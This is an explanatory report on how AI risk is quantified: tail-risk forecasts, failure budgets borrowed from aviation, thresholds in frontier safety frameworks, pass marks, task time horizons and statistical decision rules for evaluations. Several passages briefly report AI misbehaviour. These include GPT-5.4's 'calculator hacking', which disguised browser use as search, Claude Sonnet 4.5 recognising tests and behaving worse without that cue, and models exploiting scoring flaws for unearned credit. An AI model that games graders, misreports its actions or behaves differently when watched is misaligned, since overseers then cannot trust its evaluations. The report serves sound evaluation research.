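The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. They fitted the trend to the ten highest values among 100 to 1,000 queries and predicted the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000. For most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling many answers. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all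 the data.

In a smaller test that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the typical error was only a factor of about 1.5. But none of the experiments extrapolated by much more than a factor of 1,000, while popular chatbots answer billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues also assumed that future queries would resemble the test queries. Attackers who adapt to the model's answers violate that assumption. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that even innocent rewording can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

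Developers can avoid part of this problem by testing on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write a replacement. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would give bad replies after release. They then compared these forecasts with the actual rates, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

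The largest error for GPT-5.4 was far worse. The forecast for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the difference to a test environment that did not match the real one. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. However, the forecasts beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the cases in which a developer most needs a warning.

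OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a billion messages would contain 5,000 cases. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

### From acceptable harm to a tolerance

Engineers can also start with the harm they are willing to accept and work back to a failure rate. Suppose there are a million cars with automatic emergency braking, each of which brakes for an obstacle five times a year, and 1 failure in 20 seriously injures someone. If the manufacturer and the regulator accept at most 10 serious injuries a year, the calculation is as follows:

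1. Ten injuries correspond to 200 failures, since 1 in 20 causes an injury.
2. The cars brake 5 million times a year in total.
3. The tolerated failure rate p is 200 divided by 5 million, or 1 in 25,000.

The braking car's failure-rate guarantee of 1 in 1,000 would permit 5,000 failures and 250 serious injuries a year. The guarantee alone doesn't show how much harm it permits, because it leaves out the number of cars and the consequences of a failure. If the number of cars doubles, staying within the same budget requires a failure rate of 1 in 50,000, so a tolerance that was acceptable for a small trial may be too loose for a mass-market product.

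The engineers next divide the budget among the car's parts. A rate of 1 in 25,000 is 40 failures per million runs. They might allow 20 for the neural network, 10 for the sensor, 5 for the controller and 5 for the brakes. By the union bound, the total is at most 40 even if the failures are correlated. Under the zero-failure rule, they would need about 150,000 runs without a failure to show by testing alone, at 95% confidence, that the network stays within its share.

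This division works only if the car never fails while every part meets its specification. A slightly inaccurate sensor and a slightly inaccurate network may each meet their specifications but together put the distance estimate outside its tolerance. The engineers must either choose specifications that rule this out or keep part of the budget for such combinations.

### One in a billion per flight hour

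Civil aviation has the best-known budget of this kind. For large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure, usually meaning one that destroys the aircraft and kills many people, should have a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Regulators derived the figure from past accidents. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹.

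No manufacturer can confirm such a rate by testing. Doing so at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously would need more than 340 years.

Two papers from 1993 examined whether anything could shorten the testing needed for software. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered having several teams write the same program independently, so that the other versions could outvote a faulty one. If three versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, two would rarely fail in the same hour. But confirming independence would also take an impractical amount of testing, because it is a claim about extremely rare events. And in an experiment that Knight and Leveson published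 in 1986, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* shows that if nothing was known about the failure rate beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only about a 50% chance of running for another t hours. By the same reasoning, the braking car that passes 2,995 tests has only an even chance of passing the next 2,995. To be reasonably confident that a system will run for a billion hours without failing, engineers would need either about a billion hours of experience with it or very strong beliefs about the software before testing began. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other kinds of evidence, such as a careful development process, could justify beliefs that strong.

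Aviation therefore relies on several other kinds of evidence. Engineers measure the failure rate of each physical part and calculate the rate for combinations. They must also design the aircraft so that no single failure is catastrophic, however unlikely. For software, the main standard, DO-178C, requires more rigorous development when an error could do more harm, and regulators do not ask for a failure probability. At the strictest level, developers must trace every line of code to a requirement, have independent people check much of the work, and show that the tests exercise every condition that can affect a decision in the program. After an aircraft enters service, airlines report faults, and regulators can order repairs or ground the fleet.

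Some of these methods transfer poorly to neural networks. Processing a single image may run almost all of a network's code, so a test suite can cover every line and still reveal little about what the network will do with other images. Developers also cannot trace any one of the network's millions of learned numbers to a requirement.

### Stating an acceptable risk for frontier AI

People disagree about whether developers of the most capable AI systems, often called frontier AI, should state an acceptable level of risk. A risk threshold states this level directly, as the probability and severity of harm that would be too much. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. Most developers instead use capability thresholds,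 which define the capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards.

The case for risk thresholds is that they address harm directly, while a capability matters only because of the harm it might lead to. The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. If the threshold is a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per year, and experts' estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, developers cannot use the threshold to decide whether to release the model.

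*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts about such questions in autumn 2024. They answered on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| There is a lack of reliable methods for estimating risk | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
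| Thresholds from other industries may not suit AI | 0.82 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on those of other industries | 0.61 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should strictly rule out release | 0.00 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

On average, the experts wanted risk estimates to influence decisions but did not trust them enough to support a strict rule. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have made thresholds seem desirable, because it included no question about whether they were appropriate at all.

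### Fixed and marginal baselines

A limit on added risk also needs a baseline to measure from. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, compares two kinds. A fixed baseline is the situation at a chosen date, such as 2023. A marginal baseline is whatever people can already do with existing tools, including other companies' models.

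The drawback of a marginal baseline is what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose each new model may raise the yearly chance of a disaster by up to 10% of its current value. Ten models in a row could each comply and together raise the chance to 2.6 times its starting value. If the 10% limit were measured from a fixed baseline instead, the second of these models would already exceed the limit. A marginal baseline also lets the least careful company loosen the standard for everyone else, because later models are compared with what is already available, including that company's release.

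A fixed baseline has different problems. If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model, holding back a second one may prevent little harm, while the more careful company falls behind. The baseline also becomes outdated as the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI.

In June 2025, developers differed in what they compared a model's risk with. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment of a model's risk, before counting safeguards. Meta asked whether a model would make possible "net new" outcomes that existing tools could not produce. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if another company released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. It first had to announce the change and confirm that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and it had to stay more protective than the competitor. A statement that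 a model "adds no significant risk" could therefore mean different things at different companies.

### The comparison with mature industries

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers' safety frameworks fall short of basic practice in industries where far less is at stake. They reviewed five frameworks dated from December 2023 to March 2025, some of which the companies have since revised. None stated how much risk would be acceptable with all safeguards in place or described a process for producing probabilities. Collman and colleagues also object that the frameworks list dangers someone has already thought of, whereas mature industries assume they have missed something and allow for it. They want developers to estimate the total risk, including the chance that a test misses a dangerous ability, even if the number is a guess.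 They point to NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop.

The Frontier Model Forum explains why developers find it difficult to put numbers on risk. Nuclear engineers can often calculate risk from records of how often components have failed, but there are no such records for disasters that AI has yet to cause. General-purpose models also have many uses, unlike a nuclear plant, and the frameworks have to cover future models whose abilities are still unknown. Much of the concern about frontier AI is about deliberate misuse, whereas aviation mainly guards against accidents. When developers do give numbers, they often get them by asking experts. The Forum also argues that society, not developers alone, should decide how much risk to accept in return for the benefits.

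These are good reasons to expect rough estimates but weaker reasons for not stating a limit, because a limit is the amount of harm people will accept, which they can choose without knowing the current risk. A company could publish a provisional limit and let governments or the public dispute it. However, the comparison with mature industries can overstate how much those industries measure. Aviation has a numerical target for catastrophic failures, but it relies on strict development rules for software and has no measured failure rate to show that the software meets the target.

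*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* recommends, as a compromise for now, that companies first state the risk they consider acceptable, then use it to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Someone would still have to estimate how likely a disaster is once a model has a given capability, but could make and publish that estimate before any particular model was waiting for release, when the company would have less to gain from a low number.

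## Pass marks in AI safety evaluations

A company that relies on capability thresholds runs tests to tell when a model has reached one, and it has to decide what score counts as reaching it. That score is the pass mark. The braking car needed a high score, passing 99 of 100 scenarios, but in a test for dangerous capabilities a model counts as safe if it scores low.

### From a score to a decision

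Suppose a developer worries that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Its reasoning might go like this:

1. The task set is 100 questions about fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong.
2. The model's score is 58 correct answers.
3. The pass mark is 50, because trained biologists average 50.
4. The capability threshold is "can significantly help a novice make a biological weapon", and the developer treats any score above 50 as evidence that the model has reached it.
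5. The required safeguards are filters on biological questions and better protection against theft of the model.

Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed. The score of 58 may be accurate but irrelevant, because a novice may lack something other than a biologist's knowledge. Or the developer may judge the capability correctly and then install a filter that doesn't work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls for paired thresholds, so that if a measure of risk reaches a certain level, a measure of the safeguards must reach its own pass mark.

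Developers' published thresholds are mostly verbal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) collects the biological thresholds of six companies as they stood in May 2025. None of them gives a score or a rate. Four of them show how similar the wording is:

| Company | Who gets help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | "Significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
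| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" assistance | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | "Significantly assist" | Not stated |
| Amazon | People who are not experts | "Material uplift" | Other public research and tools |

The Forum acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant", so developers have to use judgement. For example, if 5 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task without the model and 10 of 100 complete it with the model, the success rate has doubled. If the numbers are 40 and 45, five more people still succeed with the model, but the rate has risen by only an eighth. A developer who measures ratios and one who measures differences could disagree about which result is significant, even though both are applying the threshold as written.

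### Ruling a danger out and detecting one

A developer can use a pass mark to show that a capability is absent or to show that it is present, and the two purposes call for different marks. Imagine 100 models that have a dangerous capability and 100 that lack it, all of which take the same test:

| Mark | Dangerous models that score below it | Harmless models that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
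| 60 | 12 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| 80 | 50 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

A rule-out mark of 40 works well. A developer who clears every model below 40 clears only one dangerous model in 100, but leaves 45 harmless ones under suspicion. A mark of 80 is better for detection because only one harmless model reaches it. If a model scores 70, it falls between the two marks and the result is inconclusive.

The serious mistake is to use a detection mark to rule out a capability. If evaluators concluded that a model lacks the capability because it scored below 80, they would clear half of the dangerous models. A rule-out mark set too high leads to false assurance, and a detection mark set too low leads to false alarms and unnecessary restrictions.

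Testers should also use different tasks to rule out a dangerous capability than to detect one. To rule it out, they want tasks that any dangerous model could do, such as answering basic questions about the relevant biology. Failing these tasks is evidence that a model lacks the capability, but passing them doesn't show that it is dangerous because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, an attacker also needs a laboratory and materials. To detect the capability, testers want something closer to the harm itself, such as an uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without the model.

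Companies do not usually rely on a single test. The Forum recommends basing the judgement on several kinds of evidence, though it says the right combination is still unclear. The rule for combining results can matter more than any single test's pass mark. Suppose there are five independent tests, each of which misses a dangerous model 10% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 10% of the time. If one flag is enough to trigger safeguards, only 1 in 100,000 dangerous models goes undetected, but 41% of harmless models trigger safeguards too. If all five tests must raise a flag, 41% of dangerous models go undetected and only 1 in 100,000 harmless models triggers safeguards.

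### When the tests stop ruling anything out

As models improve, they begin to pass the easy tests, and developers can no longer show that a capability is absent. This happens long before anyone has shown that it is present. Anthropic reached this point in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had not concluded that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, which concerns help for people with basic technical training who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model, so it released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards. OpenAI made a similar choice two months later, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

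In both cases the company was unsure whether the model had the capability and applied safeguards as a precaution. If the capability was absent, the company did extra work and some legitimate biologists had requests refused without need. If the company had instead required proof of danger before applying safeguards, any weakness in the tests would have made it more likely to release the model without them.

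### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Anthropic's policy also has a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would at the baseline rate.

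Besides the doubling itself, the second route requires that automated research or engineering, and not just more staff or computing power, plausibly account for a substantial part of it. Even greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues. The threshold would apply if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" such a doubling.

Within about three months, the company's public position changed from "not yet" to "met":

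| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Signs of acceleration by less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | First amendment to its stock market filing | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Threshold met |

The last two entries are compatible because the system card is about one model and the filing is about the company's research as a whole. According to the filing, Anthropic made its decision "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

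The rule counts expectations because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. This had already happened to Anthropic, which admitted in the first amendment that it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. On paper, at least, the rule errs towards caution, because an observed doubling would be enough on its own and counting expectations can only make the threshold easier to meet.

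The observed figures were already close to the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to the unredacted August report. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 from the report's own numbers and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

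A factor of 1.97 is too close to 2 for the difference to mean much. If a capability index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19.7, the factor is 1.97. If a researcher estimates the old rate from the same history as 9.8 points, the factor is 2.01 and the verdict changes. A factor of 2 would not have settled the matter either, because the cause of the acceleration also matters under the policy. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's November finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but that comparison does not by itself separate AI's contribution from that of money and staff.

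Outsiders can do little to check a decision that rests on forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could not share some material, including forecasts for future models. The filing doesn't say which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

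The consequences of meeting the threshold are also fairly open. In this case a number links the score to the threshold, but the safeguards that should follow are mostly stated as intentions. Anthropic said that it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy describes plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and test its safeguards thoroughly enough to find more ways around them than all its bug-bounty participants combined. The policy has more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them unilaterally.

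### The success rate behind a headline number

Acceleration is hard to measure directly, so people often use a simpler measure, the length of task that a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the 50% time horizon, the time that skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Choosing a success rate other than 50% gives a very different horizon for the same model.

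METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays experts to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. With human time on a logarithmic scale, the curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the task length at which the model succeeds with probability s gives

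t = h × ((1 − s)/s)^(1/b).

For a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the other horizons depend heavily on b:

| Success rate | Horizon if b = 1 | Horizon if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 144 hours | 1,296 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| 95% | 51 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 99% | 9.7 minutes | 6 seconds |

A model that can do two days of work may be reliable enough to trust with only ten minutes of work. Two models with the same headline number may also differ by a factor of 100 in how much work people can safely leave to them.

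METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% success rates, and finds that the two grow at very similar rates. If b stays the same, the horizon at a higher success rate trails the 50% horizon by a fixed number of doublings. For example, if b = 1 and horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon is two doublings behind the 50% horizon, or eight months. The 99% horizon is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years.

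METR does not publish a 99% horizon, and its reasons apply to strict pass marks in general. METR (2026) estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, which is close to the 299 clean tests that the zero-failure rule requires for a failure rate of 1%. The tasks would also have to be almost error-free. If 2% of them are broken, no model can score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon is zero.

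The appropriate rate depends on the question. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised should look at the strictest rate available. For misuse, a much lower rate may be enough, because an attacker who can recognise success can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed about 97% of the time.

Real attempts are less independent than that. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed third, allowing five attempts raises its overall success rate from 50% to only 66%, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks it always fails. The 50% therefore describes the set of tasks more than the agent's chance on any one of them.

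The curve may also be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This especially affects strict success rates, since they depend on how the model does on short tasks.

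The kind of task can affect a model's time horizon even more than the required success rate does. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal work. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam derived the METR-style estimates from a general index of capability rather than from METR's tests. Impossible tasks in the companies' data would also sharply lower their 80% horizons, as broken tasks would in METR's. But these problems seem unlikely to account for the whole of a 33-fold gap, and METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

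### How a pass can hide a failure

Even a sensible pass mark can mislead if the score does not mean what people think it means, most often because the test is only a proxy. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees. Two of the six were at the top of Epoch's own capability index, so anyone who had relied on the index to certify them for this work would have been wrong.

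In a test for dangerous capabilities, the same kind of gap would cause a false alarm, because the model would look more capable than it is. The proxy can also make a model look less capable than it is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that capability thresholds may miss how people use a system after release. A model that fails a test on its own may do better once somebody connects it to specialised software.

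A low score can also mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability, a problem known as weak elicitation. METR tries different agent software on a separate set of tasks before the real test, and checks afterwards that the model had a large enough token budget. Without such steps, a model may fail because of problems that a determined user would quickly fix. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that refuses a request once may still comply at least once in 10,000 attempts, as Llama-3.1-8B usually did.

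Testers sometimes evaluate a slightly different version of a model from the one that is released. METR's published time horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is for an early version from February or March 2026. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that the model launched on 7 April, and that the UK AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the early and launch versions on some of its cybersecurity tests. A rule-out result for the early version would have been weak evidence about the model at launch.

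Models can also recognise that they are being tested. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some of the model's responses included statements that the situation looked like a test. Researchers then suppressed the internal patterns associated with this recognition, and the model behaved worse in some of the tests. Its good behaviour had depended partly on signs of a test, which may be absent in ordinary use. More tests of the same kind cannot fix this, because the model may recognise those too. Tests that more closely resemble ordinary use may help, and so may experiments like Anthropic's that change the model's internal state.

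A score can be too high because the model found a flaw in the scoring program and got credit for a task it had not done. METR uses both software and people to look for such cases, and its reviewers rescore them. Counting them as successes would overstate the risk when the test measures a dangerous capability, and would treat a kind of failure as a pass when the test is meant to show that a coding agent is reliable.

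A benchmark that has become too easy gives imprecise measurements. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly saturated the test, leaving too few hard tasks to show where its ability ended. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks at the time. If a developer had promised new safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, that test could not have ruled out that a model had reached it. Harder tasks would help for a while, but in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

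Finally, a developer can choose the mark after seeing the score. Suppose 50 and 60 are both defensible marks for the 100-question biology test, and the developer has announced neither. If the model scores 58, the developer can choose 60 and give good reasons for it. The model then passes because it scored below the mark, but comparing its score with that mark no longer tests anything.

In May 2025, Anthropic relaxed the security standard that accompanied its stricter safeguards, about a week before it first put those safeguards into effect for Claude Opus 4. The new version no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees who already have access to the systems that handle the model. There may have been good practical reasons for the change, since insiders are very hard to stop. But people who read only that Anthropic had met the standard would not know that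 the company had changed it.

### What a line fixed in advance is good for

Despite these problems, the Frontier Model Forum argues that developers should set thresholds beforehand rather than simply use their judgement. Without them, it says, decisions about safeguards become more ad hoc, and companies, their partners and regulators have less time to prepare. Some safeguards take a long time to build, so a company that waits for a worrying result before deciding what to do may have nothing ready.

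Stelling and colleagues add that a company accepts some amount of risk even if it never states how much. That amount is implicit in the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot easily see or dispute it. Stating a limit also makes any later weakening visible. In the biology example, a developer that had announced a mark of 50 could still release the model after a score of 58 without new safeguards, but it would have to explain why, and everyone could see that it had broken its own rule.

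This defence works even if the mark is wrong, because a mark of 50 that should have been 45 still prevents the developer from choosing 60 afterwards. But the mark must be clear enough for a reader to tell when a model has crossed it, and most published marks are not. Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

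Many of the frameworks also don't commit the company to a specific response, using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as important as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific over time without a clear justification. If a company doesn't publish its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or merely relaxed its standards.

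The scores depend on the researchers' judgement and measure what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what they do. The benchmark is demanding for such a young field, but a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the benchmark's difficulty does not fully explain the low scores.

The wording is starting to have legal consequences. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law encourages companies to meet their commitments, but also to word them vaguely.

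Anthropic's doubling threshold is hard to measure and depends on a disputed baseline, and the company relied on unpublished forecasts to meet it. But because the policy sets the threshold at two, outsiders can test it with a calculation, which they could not do for a phrase such as "significantly assist". METR calculated a value of 1.97 from the company's own figures and said publicly that the threshold might already have been crossed.

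## Deciding when a test score lies near the limit

METR's figure of 1.97 was hard to judge against a threshold of 2 because the measurement's uncertainty was larger than the gap between the two numbers. Engineers who inspect manufactured parts handle the same problem by setting two limits. In the OIML guide, also known as JCGM 106, the tolerance limit applies to the true value and the acceptance limit applies to the measured value. The interval between the two limits is the guard band.

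Suppose a rule says that at most 1% of a chatbot's answers to a certain kind of request may be harmful. The developer draws 1,000 prompts independently at random, and the chatbot gives six harmful answers. The measured rate of 0.6% is below the limit, but the one-sided 95% upper bound from the Clopper-Pearson method is about 1.2%, so the true rate could still be above it. Whether the chatbot passes depends on the acceptance limit, which is the highest measured rate that counts as a pass.

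### Three decision rules

Under simple acceptance, the two limits are the same, so the chatbot passes with up to ten failures.

Under guarded acceptance, the acceptance limit is stricter than the tolerance limit. If the developer has to show with 95% confidence that the chatbot's true failure rate is below 1%, the chatbot can fail at most four of 1,000 tests, because the upper confidence bound is 0.91% for four failures and 1.05% for five. The guard band then runs from the acceptance limit of 0.4% to the tolerance limit of 1%.

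Guarded rejection uses a looser acceptance limit. The chatbot fails only if the test shows with 95% confidence that its rate is above 1%, which takes at least 16 failures. OIML gives the example of police using a speed radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a 100 km/h limit, they should issue tickets only from about 107 km/h.

The table gives the chance that a chatbot passes one test of 1,000 prompts.

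| True rate of harmful answers | Guarded acceptance (up to 4) | Simple acceptance (up to 10) | Guarded rejection (up to 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 82% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 44% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.8% | 10% | 82% | 99% |
| 1.0% | 3% | 58% | 95% |
| 1.2% | 0.7% | 35% | 85% |
| 2.0% | Under 0.01% | 1% | 15% |

At a true rate of 1.2%, the consumer's risk (that a bad chatbot passes) is 35% under simple acceptance. At a true rate of 0.5%, half what the rule allows, the producer's risk (that a good chatbot fails) is 56% under guarded acceptance. These figures are each for one known true rate, whereas OIML averages both risks over everything a factory produces. If the test stays the same, moving the acceptance limit lowers one risk and raises the other.

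A rule can also have a third verdict between pass and fail. *Decision rules and statements of conformity*, a 2024 guide from UKAS, the British body that accredits laboratories, includes examples that use "retest" or "undetermined". In the chatbot test, up to four failures would be a pass, 16 or more a fail, and anything between them undetermined. "Undetermined" is a fair description of six failures, but somebody still has to decide whether people may use the chatbot in the meantime.

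### What a larger test changes

With 10,000 prompts, simple acceptance allows 100 failures, and a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1.2% passes about 3% of the time instead of 35%. Guarded acceptance allows 83 failures, and a chatbot with a true rate of 0.5% almost always passes. The guard band shrinks from 0.6 percentage points to 0.17.

Test verdicts are still unreliable for chatbots very close to the limit. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.8% fails the larger guarded test about a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 1.01% passes about half the time under simple acceptance. Using more prompts narrows the range of true rates for which the verdict is mostly luck, but cannot eliminate that range.

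Developers can calculate beforehand how large a test they need. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends this calculation, called power analysis, for language models. If a developer believes that its chatbot's failure rate is 0.5% and wants at least an 80% chance of passing under guarded acceptance, it needs about 2,100 prompts, with up to 13 failures allowed. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes a similar calculation for the number of questions needed to detect a given difference between two models.

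The formula for the error bar matters too. Many evaluators use a normal approximation, estimating the standard error of a rate q from n prompts as √(q(1 − q)/n). For five failures in 1,000, this gives an upper bound of 0.87%, so the chatbot would pass, although the exact bound is 1.05%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against the approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. When there are no failures, the approximation gives an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certainly zero. Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper-Pearson method too cautious and prefer the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. In this example, the choice among these three makes no difference because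 they all allow at most four failures.

### When prompts come in clusters

Rewordings that the chatbot treats alike count as only one test. If the 1,000 prompts are ten such wordings of each of 100 requests, failures come in tens, and a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% passes the guarded test 37% of the time instead of 3%. Even a perfect score could not show that the chatbot meets the limit, because it would only support an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate.

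Most clusters are less extreme. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for prompts that belong together:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score on prompt i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different prompts from the same cluster. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. If all ten wordings always get the same score, the standard error is about 3.2 times SE₀.

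Miller found that on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in several languages, the clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, so its 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, where many questions are about the same passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles rewordings by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it estimates uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered formula is also unreliable when there are few clusters.

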